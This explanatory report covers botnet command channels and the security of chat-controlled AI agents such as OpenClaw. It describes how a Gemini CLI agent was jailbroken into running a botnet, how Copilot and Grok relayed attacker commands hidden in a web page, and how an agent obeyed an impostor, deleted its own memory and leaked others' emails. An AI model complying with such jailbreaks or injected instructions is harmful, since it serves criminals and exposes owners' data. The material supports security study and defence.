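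Besides controlling ChaosBot through Discord, its operators used it to install a tool that opened another route into the victim's network through an Amazon server. They also tried to set up a connection through Visual Studio Code, Microsoft's code editor, but failed because the installer required them to choose a login method from a menu and ChaosBot couldn't relay their choice.

Another group, UNC5174, seems to have chosen Discord as a backup. *UNC5174 Group's Discord Bot Backdoor Malware*, by the South Korean security company AhnLab, describes a break-in in which the group kept replacing its backdoors with new ones. One of them logged in to Discord with a bot account. ChaosBot has to keep checking Discord for new messages, but this backdoor registered to receive each one as it arrived. It ran the command, posted the output to Discord and deleted its temporary copy. AhnLab found the backdoor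 through files left on the disk and network traffic records.

AhnLab estimates that the attackers wrote fewer than 100 lines of code, because a free software library for Discord bot accounts supplied most of what they needed. SDBot's published source code had similarly saved IRC operators work, but they still needed a server. On 24 November 2025, only one of 64 scanners, AhnLab's, detected the file. Attackers have continued to use Discord since then. Arghire reports that CikaBika Bot lets them examine infected computers, run commands and steal data.

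### AI services that carry orders

An AI service can relay an operator's commands to infected machines, much as Twitter did, and an AI model can choose the commands. Either can happen without the other. The table separates these two functions in five cases from 2025 and 2026.

| Case | What carried the orders | Who or what chose them |
|---|---|---|
| SesameOp | Storage in OpenAI's Assistants API | The operator |
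| Copilot and Grok demonstration | An AI assistant that fetched a web page | The researchers |
| CLOSEDQUORUM | Replies from up to four AI services | The models, by vote |
| ToxNetV2 | A peer-to-peer network | The operator, partly from a model's proposals |
| Gemini CLI botnet | The operator's own web server | The operator set the aim and a model worked out the commands |

An API, or application programming interface, lets a program use another company's service. OpenAI's Assistants API let developers create custom assistants, each with a name, a description and instructions. The SesameOp malware used these fields to manage its orders. It logged in with a built-in key and read the list of assistants. A word in the description field signaled whether to wait or collect an order, and the instructions field identified which stored message to open. SesameOp fetched the message, deleted it from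 OpenAI's service and ran the order. It then posted the result as another message and created a new assistant to show the operator where to find it.

Microsoft discovered the SesameOp backdoor in July 2025 while investigating a break-in at an organisation where the intruders had been active for several months. Investigators noticed that some of Microsoft's programming tools were loading unusual files, and they found SesameOp when they searched for other tools doing the same. They concluded that the attackers wanted long-term access for espionage.

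SesameOp encrypted its orders and results before they reached OpenAI, so the company could not read them just by looking at its stored messages. OpenAI could still identify the account and API key, and it disabled both. It found that the account had made only a limited number of API calls and had not used any models, so a search only for harmful conversations with a model would have found none.

Check Point Research's *AI in the Middle* (2026) demonstrates a command channel with no account or key to disable. The researchers used Microsoft's Copilot and xAI's Grok, AI assistants that could read web pages for visitors who had not logged in. A test program on a Windows computer opened an assistant in a hidden browser window and asked it to summarise a website the researchers controlled. The program put information about the computer in the web address, and the assistant's summary returned a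 command that opened the Windows calculator. The services had some safeguards against passing on sensitive data, but the researchers got around them.

Here a model read the command and repeated it, but it did not decide what the infected computer should do, because the researchers had written the command into their web page beforehand. To a network administrator, the computer seemed to be contacting only Copilot or Grok. An attacker using this method would first have to infect the computer by other means, then keep a website running for the assistant to visit. Closing that website would interrupt the channel, and the AI company could also restrict what its assistant fetches for anonymous visitors. Check Point informed Microsoft and xAI of its findings. The experiment shows that the method can work, but it does not show that criminals have adopted it.

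### Models that choose orders

CLOSEDQUORUM, malware designed to steal passwords and cryptocurrency wallets from Windows computers, gives models much more influence. According to Fetterman, a researcher at the security company Cisco Talos, it can query up to four models: DeepSeek, Qwen, Mistral and Google's Gemini. It prompts them one after another for the next step, counts their answers as votes and carries out the most popular action. The developer limited the models to a set of choices, much like the fixed command list of an old IRC bot, except that models select the command instead of a person.

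Fetterman worked out the design from the program's code. The publicly distributed version had placeholders instead of keys for the AI services, so Talos could not observe a complete attack, and we do not know whether the models would comply or make useful choices. Fetterman also linked the developer to posts from as early as 2025 on criminal forums about payment card fraud.

A working version would still need the AI companies, which could cancel its keys, as OpenAI did with SesameOp's. Because the malware takes a vote among the available models, it might continue after losing one of them. The design relies on several companies instead of a command server, and each company can see the questions sent to its own model.

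In ToxNetV2, a botnet of Linux machines, a person still approves most of an AI model's suggestions. Joe Security's *ToxNetV2*, published in August 2026, describes a peer-to-peer network in which only one machine, the controller, consults the model. The controller sends the model, which is hosted by the chip company NVIDIA, information about the botnet and about its own condition, such as memory and disk use. The other bots scan for new targets and carry out attacks.

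When the model replies, the controller picks out any proposed actions that follow a set format and queues them. These actions can include running a command, changing a file or logging in to another machine. The operator then approves them, except for some minor record-keeping tasks that the controller can do by itself. But one command approves the whole queue, so an operator in a hurry could run a long list without reading it.

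Researchers have a fuller record of a botnet that a Russian-speaking criminal ran with Gemini CLI, Google's AI agent for the command line. TrendAI's *Six Minutes to Compromise* draws on more than 200 session logs from March and April 2026. The operator, who used the name "bandcampro", controlled eight computers at a dental clinic and had access to its patient database. The agent ran on the operator's side, while the infected machines ran a simple script that checked a web server for commands every five seconds.

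The operator wrote to Gemini in ordinary Russian, asking, for example, which machines were online or what interesting files a front-desk computer held. Gemini turned each request into commands, sent them through the server and reported back. According to Help Net Security's *Russian cybercriminal used jailbroken Gemini CLI to rebuild botnet infrastructure* (2026), the operator had posed as an authorised security tester and told Gemini to leave out warnings and save any passwords it found.

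When firewalls and antivirus programs began to block the botnet's old connections, the operator asked Gemini to move it to a new server. Gemini followed a short guide it had helped write, and the new server was running six minutes later, which is the time given in TrendAI's title. The bots took longer to return. When the operator came back from a break, none of them were connected, and Gemini traced the problem to the old server, which was still receiving some of the traffic. All the bots were back two hours and 40 minutes after the move began.

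TrendAI's finding that the agent did all the coding is more informative than its claim that the operator did just 11% of the work. The 11% is the operator's share of the text in the logs, and a person can direct a lot of work with a short message. The operator's instructions, server details and migration guide together fitted into three text files of about five kilobytes, which anyone could copy and give to another agent. TrendAI argues that this makes a botnet's servers almost disposable, although someone still has to infect the computers.

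In February 2026, Check Point Research judged that malware that queries a model while it runs was still largely experimental, and that ordinary programming could often do the same job. CLOSEDQUORUM does not overturn that judgement, because nobody has seen it complete an attack. The Gemini CLI botnet shows that an agent can already be useful to an operator who remains in charge. In most of the cases in Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026), AI likewise carried out or coordinated the operation, while people chose the targets and reviewed the stolen data. One Russian espionage group used an AI-assisted process to rebuild its tools automatically when security products detected them. Anthropic selected the cases, so they do not show what share of all attacks work this way.

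Operators who rely on a model also risk having it refuse their requests. The operator "Bandcampro" asked Gemini for a program that would spread through a network and infect as many machines as possible. Gemini had complied with requests to run the botnet, but it refused to write this program, even when the operator described the request as a test. According to the logs, the operator moved on to another task when they could not get around a refusal. Several other times, Gemini refused to do a task but suggested how the operator could do it by hand.

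## How does an AI agent take instructions from a messaging app?

The criminal who ran a botnet with Gemini CLI typed requests into a terminal, but OpenClaw users can message their agents from a phone, in the same app they use for friends and family. *ASTELD* (2026), a framework for classifying agents, points out that these instructions therefore arrive through channels designed for people to talk to each other, not for controlling machines. IRC botnets repurposed a chat system in the same way.

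Peter Steinberger released OpenClaw, formerly called Clawdbot and Moltbot, in late 2025. Its code is public, so researchers can trace how it handles a message. Their findings probably apply to other products too, since *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026) reports that companies frequently base their own agents on open-source projects like OpenClaw or copy the code outright.

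### From a Telegram message to a reply

Suppose an owner on a train writes to an agent on a laptop at home: "Find the minutes of the June residents' meeting and send me a summary." The gateway fetches the message from Telegram by long polling. According to OpenClaw's *Telegram message behavior*, the gateway saves new messages in a queue and processes those from each chat in order. Only one program at a time can poll Telegram with a given bot token. If Telegram keeps reporting a conflict, another program is using the same token. It may be a forgotten second installation or a program run by someone who stole the token.

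In OpenClaw, each messaging app has a channel plugin that converts incoming messages into a standard format. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (2026), a forensic study of OpenClaw, explains that the rest of the software can then work the same way whether a message came from Telegram, WhatsApp or Slack. If the sender is approved, the gateway waits 300 milliseconds in case another line follows, then combines the lines into one request. Commands such as "stop" skip the wait.

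The gateway then picks a session, the stored conversation to which the message belongs. According to OpenClaw's *Messages* page, private chats with an agent share one main session, while each group or channel has its own. An owner can therefore start a task on Telegram and ask about it on WhatsApp. If two approved people write to the agent privately, they also share that session unless the owner turns on separate ones. The false owner in the study by Shapira and colleagues probably succeeded on the second attempt partly because the agent's earlier refusal was stored in another channel's session.

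If the agent is working when a new message arrives, the message joins the current run by default, so the owner can add "I meant July" during a search. Owners can instead set new messages to queue or to abort the current run.

A language model keeps no memory between requests, so each time the gateway has to send it everything relevant, including the chat history, the tools the agent may use and its skills, which are instructions for particular kinds of task. In a Telegram group, the gateway also adds recent messages that were not addressed to the agent, up to 50 by default, and labels them as untrusted. OpenClaw warns that an allowlist mainly controls who can trigger the agent and does not fully filter what the agent reads.

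The model might first request a search command to find the minutes. The gateway runs the command on the laptop and returns the output to the model, which might then request the contents of one of the files. The exchange continues until the model writes an answer instead of another request.

The search can extend beyond one folder. *Exploring the Security Risks of AI Assistants like OpenClaw* (McCauley, Schulz and colleagues, 2026), a study for the security company HiddenLayer, reports that in February 2026 the agent was discouraged from touching files outside its own folder only by a line in the system prompt, the standing instructions that the gateway gives the model. Nothing enforced that line unless the owner had turned on the sandbox. The agent also ran its tools without asking the owner for approval.

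The gateway sends the finished summary back to Telegram. The model does not choose the app for an ordinary reply. While the agent works, the owner sees a single status message that changes as the task proceeds. By default, this message leaves out failed commands, so a status message that shows no errors does not mean that every step worked.

If the owner had added "and send Maria a copy on WhatsApp", the agent would have needed its message tool. By default, OpenClaw lets agents use this tool to write to other conversations and other apps. This is convenient, but it also means an order in one chat can lead the agent to send information out through another. Owners who want to prevent this have to restrict the tool themselves.

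### Instructions in files the agent can edit

An IRC bot's operator usually had to install a new version to change how the bot behaved. OpenClaw defines much of an agent's behaviour in ordinary text files, in a folder called the workspace. *OpenClaw AI Agents*, a page by Bau Lab, a research group that runs such agents, notes that editing these files doesn't require compiling or installing anything.

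AGENTS.md contains the main rules of behaviour. SOUL.md describes the agent's persona, IDENTITY.md gives its name and emoji, and USER.md describes the owner. MEMORY.md holds the agent's long-term memory, and HEARTBEAT.md lists things to check regularly. A March 2026 copy of OpenClaw's *system prompt* page lists all six among the files the gateway sends to the model on every turn. The agent reads daily memory notes from disk only when it looks something up. Shapira and colleagues add that the gateway skips blank files and cuts off long ones, by default at 20,000 characters.

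Bau Lab gives a slightly different account, in which the agent opens SOUL.md and MEMORY.md itself, following an instruction in AGENTS.md. An agent that failed to follow that instruction would work without its persona or its memories.

If the owner replies to the summary with "keep these to five lines in future", the agent can record the preference in MEMORY.md, and next month's summary will probably be shorter. The file is only text that the model takes into account. TOOLS.md, another workspace file, offers guidance on tools but does not control which ones are available, so a rule there against deleting files does not remove the agent's ability to delete them.

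McCauley and colleagues object to letting the agent edit these files at all. They compare this arrangement with "write xor execute", a rule in conventional computer security that prevents a program from modifying the instructions it is running. An OpenClaw agent can rewrite the text that will guide its next session. If an outsider tricks it into adding a line, the line stays after the conversation ends. They recommend that the owner approve any change to the system prompt, skills or tools.

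Such approvals would make the agent somewhat less convenient. Many owners want an agent that learns their habits without asking for confirmation each time, and an owner who sees dozens of requests a day may stop reading them. OpenClaw's protection has so far been narrower. By July 2026 it had blocked the agent's settings tool from changing which shell commands need approval. That block applies to one tool, so an agent with an unrestricted shell might still be able to edit the settings file directly.

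An agent can delegate part of a job to sub-agents. According to the May 2026 release notes for *npm openclaw 2026.5.24-beta.2*, sub-agents now receive only AGENTS.md and TOOLS.md by default. A sub-agent that searches for the minutes does not need the information the owner has given the main agent over several months.

### Heartbeats and scheduled jobs

An owner can leave instructions in HEARTBEAT.md for an agent to follow while the owner is asleep, much as an operator could leave commands for IRC bots in the channel topic before going away. At each heartbeat, every 30 minutes by default, the gateway sends the model a standard message telling it to read the file and follow it strictly. OpenClaw lengthens the interval to an hour for owners who connect to Anthropic's models with certain kinds of login. The file can set a separate interval for each task, such as every 30 minutes for urgent email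 and every two hours for the calendar.

If nothing needs attention during a heartbeat, the model answers with a set phrase, which the gateway discards. The gateway skips the heartbeat to save money if the task list file is empty. Without any such file, however, it goes ahead with the heartbeat and leaves the model to choose its own next step. An owner who wants to stop heartbeats must therefore set the interval to zero rather than delete the file.

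Heartbeats normally run in the main session, so whatever the agent reads during one can become part of the conversation the owner later resumes. They are also expensive, because the gateway sends the whole conversation each time and AI companies charge by the token, a fragment of a word. OpenClaw estimates that a heartbeat with a long history uses about 100,000 tokens, or nearly five million a day at 48 heartbeats. Running each one in a fresh session cuts that to 2,000–5,000 tokens per heartbeat and keeps the text of strangers' emails out of the main conversation.

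By default, a heartbeat does not send its results to any messaging app. The agent can still use its tools, so it could read email and change a file without anything appearing in the owner's Telegram chat. OpenClaw's web interface also hides the heartbeat prompts and all-clear answers, although the transcript on disk can contain them.

Scheduled jobs suit tasks that have to happen at a particular time. Version 2.0 of OpenClaw presents them as "Automations". *Day 4｜不用每次都叫它* (eden123, 2026), a Chinese-language tutorial, gives the examples of a single reminder in 20 minutes and a summary of the day's appointments at eight every morning. The job starts a turn in which the agent can look things up and use tools before it reports back. A scheduled job can run in its own session, and heartbeats wait until it has finished. Neither scheduled jobs nor heartbeats work when the gateway is off, so an owner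 who closes the laptop at night will not get the morning summary.

Events from other services can also wake an agent. OpenClaw is supposed to withhold the owner's rights from a heartbeat triggered by an untrusted event. GitLab's *CVE-2026-43566* (2026), a security advisory published in April, reports that this safeguard failed to cover events arriving by webhook.

### Other agents that people steer through chat

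AlexClaw, another self-hosted agent, handles some messages without a model. According to its documentation, a dispatcher compares each message with a list of commands, such as those for showing the system's status or running a stored workflow. Only text that matches no command goes to the model as conversation. A listed command therefore always runs the same function and needs no interpretation, as with SDBot's list of command words. This gives only partial protection because some commands fetch web pages and any free text still reaches the model.

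OmicClaw, an agent for analysing biological data, relies on its owner to specify the permitted users when starting the program. OmicVerse's *OmicClaw Telegram Tutorial* gives a full start command with places for a Telegram username and a numerical ID. The shorter command it recommends contains only the bot token, not the permitted users, so an owner who copies it should check who can message the agent. OpenClaw, by contrast, makes strangers on Telegram wait for approval by default.

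NVIDIA's NemoClaw runs an OpenClaw agent and adds its own connection to Telegram. According to *Which Open-Source Runtime Supports a Telegram Bridge* (NVIDIA, 2026), a setup program takes the bot token and registers it with OpenShell, a separate component that supplies credentials. This changes how the software handles the token, but the owner still creates the bot account on Telegram and sends it orders in the usual way.

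OpenClaw recommends one trusted user per gateway, so a company that wanted to give agents to fifty employees would need many gateways or a product built for sharing. GoClaw, a rewrite of OpenClaw, is meant for several customers on one installation, and its makers advertise full separation between them.

### How many gateways were exposed?

McCauley and colleagues reported on 3 February 2026 that OpenClaw had quickly gained more than 100,000 GitHub stars, which users give to projects that interest them. Stars do not measure how many people installed the software. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, had more than 1.5 million registered accounts at the time, but Moltbook could not verify that an agent was behind each one.

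The exposure figures are more reliable because they come from machines that responded on the internet. McCauley and colleagues used Shodan, a search engine for connected devices, to find more than 17,000 OpenClaw gateways that anyone could reach. They identified each gateway's version from the names of the files its web page loaded, which change between versions. About a third ran versions that predated the fix for a flaw that let an attacker run commands on the machine if its owner visited a malicious web page.

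A gateway that could be reached from the internet might still refuse outsiders, because gateways required a password or similar proof by default. An earlier flaw, however, had let some outside connections pass as local ones and skip this check. The count also leaves out every gateway that was closed to the internet, and an owner can use Telegram without an open port. The count is therefore a poor guide to the total number of users, or to how many agents an outsider could reach through a chat message or web page.

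The February figure also does not describe the present, because the software has changed a great deal since then. Rudolph (2026) reports in *OpenClaw 2.0, Accidentally* that the project issued 106 releases in 230 days, then paused for nearly seven weeks to prepare version 2.0. That version came out on 30 August with work from 933 contributors and contained about half of all the code changes the project had ever accepted. Before the pause, a new release came out about every two days, so many owners were bound to fall behind.

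### Which early defaults have changed?

OpenClaw's heartbeat instructions have become narrower. On 7 January 2026, *Heartbeat (Gateway)* (OpenClaw, 2026) gave a standard message telling the agent to consider outstanding tasks and sometimes check on its human during the day. In the 13 January version of the page, OpenClaw sent the results to the owner's last contact by default. By April, OpenClaw had changed both the message and the default destination.

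Sandboxing and the storage of secrets have changed less. The table's entries for version 2.0 come from ClawBeat's *OpenClaw 2.0 pours glitter on slow-burning security dumpster fire* (2026), which summarizes an article in The Register, and its entries for February come from McCauley and colleagues.

| Default | January or February 2026 | Later in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Heartbeat message to the model | Read the task file, consider outstanding tasks, check on the owner | Follow the task file strictly and do not repeat old tasks from earlier chats |
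| Where heartbeat results go | The last contact | No messaging app |
| Sandbox | Off | A new sandbox for untrusted code, also off |
| Keys and bot tokens | Unencrypted in a settings file | A local store for secrets is available, also unencrypted |

The narrower heartbeat message makes an agent less likely to revive a forgotten task. Not sending the results anywhere reduces unwanted messages but also removes one way for an owner to notice that the agent did something strange during a heartbeat.

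An ordinary installation of the gateway accepts connections only from its own computer by default. This was already the case in February, so the 17,000 exposed gateways were mostly the result of how people had set them up. OpenClaw's container images, ready-made packages that many people use on rented servers, are an important exception. According to its documentation in November 2026, they still accept connections from outside by default, and OpenClaw tells owners to combine them with authentication.

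An outside review has also led to changes that owners cannot see in their settings. ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026) reports that the security company Trail of Bits confirmed 24 flaws, two of high severity and none critical. OpenClaw has fixed all those it could act on. In some cases, limits on what an agent could do were lost as a request passed through several steps. The reviewers also concluded that long-running tasks need fresh permission checks, so that an agent stops acting for someone as soon as the owner withdraws that person's access.

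## How does a bot or an agent check who sent an order?

IRC gave a bot little help in recognising its operator. Anyone could take a nickname that wasn't in use, so a bot that obeyed a nickname would have obeyed whoever used it next. Operators therefore relied on passwords. Besides the server and channel passwords, they used one for giving orders. The operator typed it in a login command, and each bot compared it with the password in its own code. If the two matched, the bot accepted that user's orders for the rest of the session.

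Some bots also checked the operator's host, the part of an IRC user's identity that shows where the connection comes from. A rival who had learned the password but connected from somewhere else got no response. However, the IRC server supplies each user's host and its administrator can alter it, so anyone who took over the server could get past the check.

### How rivals stole botnets

A rival who captured a bot could get into the channel the same way researchers did, and often got the login password too. An operator could scramble the password stored in the bot, but still had to send the real one over the network to log in, usually as readable text. If the operator typed it in the channel, the server sent it to every member, including any decoy.

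Rivals could also pick up passwords on computers they already controlled. Some bots included a packet sniffer, a tool that records network traffic, which operators mostly used to steal people's logins. The Honeynet Project notes that if a computer belonged to two botnets, one operator's sniffer could collect the other botnet's details. The project's example of a home computer with 16 different bots shows that operators did share machines, whether they knew it or not.

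The rival then entered the channel, logged in and ordered the bots to move to another server or install a different program. The original operator returned to find the bots gone. Kaiten, a small bot for Unix and Linux, had such a weak login check that the Honeynet Project considered its botnets very easy to hijack. Rivals could also easily guess the password if an operator had compiled published source code without changing the default.

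### What a Telegram bot token gives away

A Telegram bot token is a password that lets a program use a bot account, but it does not identify who wrote the messages that arrive there. An analyst who extracts the token from malware such as ToxicEye can often read the operator's old messages.

A bot account cannot ask Telegram for a list of its past messages, but it can forward an old message if it supplies the chat number and the message number. The malware usually contains the chat number, because it sends stolen data to that chat. An analyst with the bot's token can therefore try one message number after another and have the orders, replies and files forwarded to a different chat. Collecting new messages is more likely to alert the operator, because two programs that poll Telegram with the same token interfere with each other.

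An operator who discovers this has no good remedy, because Telegram can cancel the token and issue a new one, but every installed copy of the malware still contains the old token and would lose contact. An agent's owner in the same position only has to change a setting on one machine.

An outsider cannot give orders with a bot's token alone, because messages sent with it come from the bot account, not the operator. They would have to write to the bot account from an ordinary Telegram account. The malware will ignore that message if it compares the sender's account number with the operator's, but without that check it will accept orders from anyone who finds the bot account. Similarly, a thief with an agent's token could read what the owner writes and reply in the agent's name, but could not use the token to pose as the owner.

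OpenClaw has itself leaked tokens. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) classified 470 security advisories from 31 January to 15 April 2026. In one case, OpenClaw wrote Telegram bot tokens into its detailed logs, which an owner might post online when asking for help.

### Signed orders

The sender and receiver must both know a password, so a thief can steal it from either. Digital signatures avoid this problem with a pair of keys. The sender signs an order with a private key, and the receiver checks it with a public key. Someone who takes a bot apart finds only the public key, which cannot produce signatures.

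Conficker, a worm that appeared in November 2008 and infected millions of Windows computers, ran a downloaded file only if its operators had signed it. Each day its first version calculated 250 web addresses from the date and looked there for new programs to run, much as HAMMERTOSS later did with Twitter usernames. The operators needed to register only one of those addresses, but anyone else who worked out the list could register one too. Without the signature check, they could have taken over the infected computers. Defenders who registered the addresses could watch infected computers connect, but could not send them a program that Conficker would accept.

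Conficker used a signature method called RSA. The signer chooses a number N, the product of two secret primes, and a matching pair of exponents, a private *d* and a public *e*. A hash function turns the order into a number *h*, and even a small change to the order should produce a different *h*. The signer then raises *h* to the power *d*, divides the result by N, and uses the remainder as the signature, written *s* = *h^d* mod N. The receiver calculates *s^e* mod N and accepts the order only if the result equals the hash of the text it received.

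With toy values of N = 33, *d* = 7 and *e* = 3, an order whose hash is 5 gets the signature 5^7 mod 33 = 14. The receiver calculates 14^3 mod 33 and gets 5, which matches the hash. Anyone can factor 33 into 3 × 11 and work out the private exponent, so real keys need a much larger N. Conficker's first version used an N of about 300 digits, and its second used more than 1,200.

A valid signature shows who approved an order, but it stays valid if somebody records the order and sends it again, which is called a replay. To prevent this, the sender can sign the recipient's name and a counter together with the order. The recipient stores the last counter it accepted and requires a higher one next time.

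Suppose the last order bot 17 accepted was number 41. The operator sends it order 42, a request for its Windows version, and a rival records the message.

| What bot 17 receives | Signature | Counter | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The genuine order 42, with hash 5 and signature 14 | Valid: 14^3 mod 33 = 5 | 42 is higher than 41 | The bot obeys and stores 42 |
| A forged order 43 to join the rival's channel, with hash 8 and the copied signature 14 | Invalid: the result is still 5, not 8 | Not checked | The bot ignores it |
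| An exact copy of order 42, sent a day later | Valid | 42 is not higher than 42 | The bot ignores it |

The rival cannot send the recorded order to bot 18 either, because the signed text names bot 17. But a thief attacking a botnet that used passwords only needed to resend a recorded login.

The counter has weaknesses. If someone restores the machine from a backup, the bot may return to an older counter value and accept an order it has already carried out. If order 44 arrives before order 43, the bot will reject order 43 even though it is genuine. Signatures also have a limit. They prove only that the sender had the private key, so police who seize the operator's computer could sign orders too.

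### Pairing codes and allowlists

An agent's owner logs in to Telegram, which attaches the owner's account number to each message, and the gateway checks that number against its allowlist. The owner does not normally sign the messages, so the gateway relies on Telegram for the sender's identity. Anyone who takes over the owner's Telegram account can therefore also give orders to the agent.

With a webhook, the gateway also has to check that the message came from the platform. Suwansathit and colleagues found ten advisories in which OpenClaw had failed to do this, often because of an exception for connections that seemed to come from the same machine or through a trusted relay. In the part of OpenClaw that handles Twilio, a phone and text message service, the exception was an option described in the instructions as "less secure". The fixes require a code calculated from the message and a secret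 shared by the platform and the gateway. Someone who stole this secret could forge messages, which they could not do with a public key.

A new sender usually gets onto the allowlist by pairing. According to OpenClaw's *Pairing*, the gateway sends an eight-character code that expires after an hour. The code leaves out 0, O, 1 and I, which are easy to confuse.

The code only helps the owner match a request to a person. It can't serve as a password, because the gateway gives it to any stranger who writes. An impostor can ask for access under a friend's name, and the owner then has to notice that the account is wrong. The settings page shows the sender's account ID, but an owner who has never seen the friend's ID will need to ask the friend for the code some other way.

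The gateway keeps at most three requests waiting for each of its accounts on a platform and ignores the rest. This limits spam, but someone with three accounts could delay a genuine request.

Pairing lets a person send the agent private messages but doesn't give them access through group chats, which have a separate allowlist. OpenClaw also distinguishes between people who may talk to the agent and a command owner, who can restart the gateway, change its settings and approve shell commands. If nobody has that role yet, the first person approved from the command line gets it automatically, whereas on the settings page the owner has to tick a box to grant it. A new user who approves a friend from the command line before setting up their own account could therefore give the friend control of the agent.

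A few workplace chat services work differently. On ClickClack, for example, OpenClaw trusts everyone in the workspace by default, so the agent's security depends on who can invite new members. OpenClaw also supports IRC, whose basic protocol still has no permanent account number to put on an allowlist.

### Names that anyone could copy

Most chat platforms give each account a permanent ID and a readable name. Names are easier to type into an allowlist, and several of OpenClaw's channel plugins accepted them.

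OpenClaw's adapter for Nextcloud Talk, a chat system that organisations can run themselves, compared the owner's allowlist with the sender's permanent ID and, if that failed, with the sender's display name. If "alice" was on the list, any user could get access by changing their display name to "alice". Suwansathit and colleagues found that OpenClaw's own tests had confirmed that matching by name worked but did not check whether it was safe. The fix removed the display-name comparison.

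Telegram usernames caused a similar problem. They are unique, but a person can give one up and somebody else can claim it. GitLab's *CVE-2026-28480* (2026) records that OpenClaw identified senders by these usernames instead of by their permanent account numbers. After the fix in February, OpenClaw rewrote one of its tests. The test had required the gateway to accept a listed username, and the new version required the gateway to block one.

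OpenClaw also provided a repair tool that looks up the usernames in an old allowlist and replaces them with numbers. OpenClaw describes this conversion as "best-effort". If a username now belongs to someone else, the lookup will presumably return the new holder's number and make the mistake permanent. It is safer for owners to check the numbers with the people they meant to allow.

Suwansathit and colleagues examined 35 advisories about OpenClaw's messaging adapters and attributed 13 of them to matching senders by names that can be changed. Each adapter had its own code for checking senders, so fixing one did not fix the others. The researchers argue that a single shared function would have prevented all 13 flaws. Their sample size matches the number of such advisories on file in February. By mid-April there were 119, so there may have been more than 13 name-matching flaws.

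Five more flaws became known in the following months. IANS's *OpenClaw Zero-Days Allow Attackers to Hijack Agents Across Messaging Platforms* (2026) reports that Philip Garabandic, a security engineer, found them with an AI tool that looked for patterns from earlier OpenClaw flaws. The five new flaws affected Slack, Discord, Microsoft Teams, the open chat network Matrix and the Vietnamese messaging app Zalo.

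VPNCentral's *Five OpenClaw Flaws Let Attackers Hijack Trusted AI Agent Access* explains why checking permanent IDs had not been enough. The adapters could check IDs correctly while running, but at startup they converted any names on the allowlist into IDs. An attacker could change their display name to an approved person's and wait for the gateway to restart. The gateway would then look up the name, find the attacker's account and store its ID as trusted. The attacker would then pass the ID check even after changing the name back.

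IANS writes that attackers only needed to work out the name of one trusted user. VPNCentral writes that they also needed a gateway whose allowlist contained names, and a restart at the right time. According to the advisory in Corgea's *OpenClaw*, the practical effect of the Discord flaw also depends on how the owner has set up the agent.

The official severity scores, which run from 0 to 10, differ across the five flaws. The score is 8.6 for Discord in OSV's *CVE-2026-53849* (2026), for Slack in OSV's *GHSA-c29c-2q9c-pc86* (2026) and for Zalo in OSV's *CVE-2026-53857* (2026). GitLab's *CVE-2026-53811* (2026) describes the Matrix flaw in almost the same words as the Slack one. The Teams flaw, however, scores only 2.3 in OSV's *CVE-2026-62224* (2026). That score is based on the assumption that an attack needs particular conditions and would do little damage, while the Discord, Slack and Zalo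 scores are based on no special conditions and serious damage. If all five flaws needed a restart, the Teams score reflects the difficulty of an attack more realistically, but it is probably too low for an agent with an unrestricted shell.

IANS calls all five flaws critical, a label that applies only to scores of 9.0 and above in the scoring system. OpenClaw fixed the Zalo, Discord and Teams flaws in versions 2026.5.3, 2026.5.7 and 2026.5.12. On Discord, OpenClaw now turns off direct matching by name by default and recommends permanent IDs. An owner can also admit everyone with a particular Discord role, but then anyone who can assign that role can grant access to the agent.

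OffSeq's *CVE-2026-100575* (2026), published in September, reports a later flaw in OpenClaw's Slack adapter, which did not properly apply the allowlist in private conversations with several people. A participant whom the owner had not approved could start the agent and reach its tools and data. The flaw had a severity score of 8.7, and OpenClaw fixed it in version 2026.8.1. Listing permanent IDs instead of names could not have prevented it, because the adapter failed to enforce the list itself.

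### The false owner in *Agents of Chaos*

If a gateway lets several people write to an agent, the model may have to work out which of them is the owner. Shapira and colleagues studied this situation, among others, in *Agents of Chaos*. They ran six OpenClaw agents, each on its own virtual machine. Four used the model Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. The agents had email accounts, unrestricted shells and access to Discord, where their owners and other people could write to them.

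Over the two weeks, the twenty researchers tried to make the agents fail in any way they could think of. The paper presents eleven case studies but does not estimate how often agents fail, because the aim was to find examples, and one example is enough to show that a weakness exists.

In Case 8, a researcher impersonated the owner of an agent called Ash on Discord. The researcher had repeatedly asked Ash for sensitive information about other users, and Ash had said that such requests should go to its owner, Chris. When the researcher used the display name "Chris" in the same channel, the disguise failed because Ash checked the user ID. In a new private channel, Ash could not see its earlier warnings about this person, and the display name and the tone of the messages convinced it. Ash deleted its memory, tool settings and persona, and began preparing to shut down the system. The researcher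 also changed the agent's name and reassigned administrative access.

A Discord user ID is the same in every channel, so the agent could have used it to detect the impostor in the second channel as it did in the first. Shapira and colleagues suggest adding the owner's user ID to the agent's standing instructions, so that the agent has it in every conversation. They consider this only a partial solution, because an agent may also work on platforms that lack a reliable ID. The model would also still have to compare the IDs each time, which a gateway can do more dependably in ordinary code before the model sees the message.

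The researcher may not have needed the disguise for less drastic requests. In case 2, agents did most of what people other than their owners asked, as long as it did not look harmful. Ash gave one researcher a list of 124 emails, most of them unrelated to that researcher, and later the text of nine. Another agent, Doug, refused to arrange a meeting with its owner but revealed the owner's private email address. Even a perfect identity check would not have prevented this, because the agents were willing to work for people they knew were not their owners.

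### A genuine order to read a hostile page

Suppose an agent checks its orders as strictly as bot 17 does. Its owner signs order 43, which asks for a summary of a web page. The signature is valid, the counter is new and the order names the right agent. The agent opens the page, where a stranger has hidden an instruction to send out the owner's private files. The agent may follow that instruction even though nobody has forged or replayed an order, because the check covered only the owner's request and not the text on the page.

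A signature on the page would not solve this, because it could show who published the page, but a trustworthy publisher may still display comments or advertisements written by other people. The "constitution" in case 10 of *Agents of Chaos* also reached the agent as a document, not as a message from its owner.

*Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (2026) distinguishes between attackers who write to an agent and attackers who control pages, documents or emails that it retrieves. A chat with an approved person can also contain strangers' text. By default, OpenClaw keeps quoted text and earlier thread messages as received, even if their authors are not on the allowlist, but owners can restrict this text to approved senders. GCVE's *GHSA-QM77-8QJP-4VCM* (2026) describes a flaw that let Slack messages bypass that restriction. When an approved person replied in a thread, the gateway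 also gave the model messages from unapproved people. OpenClaw fixed the flaw in version 2026.4.2.

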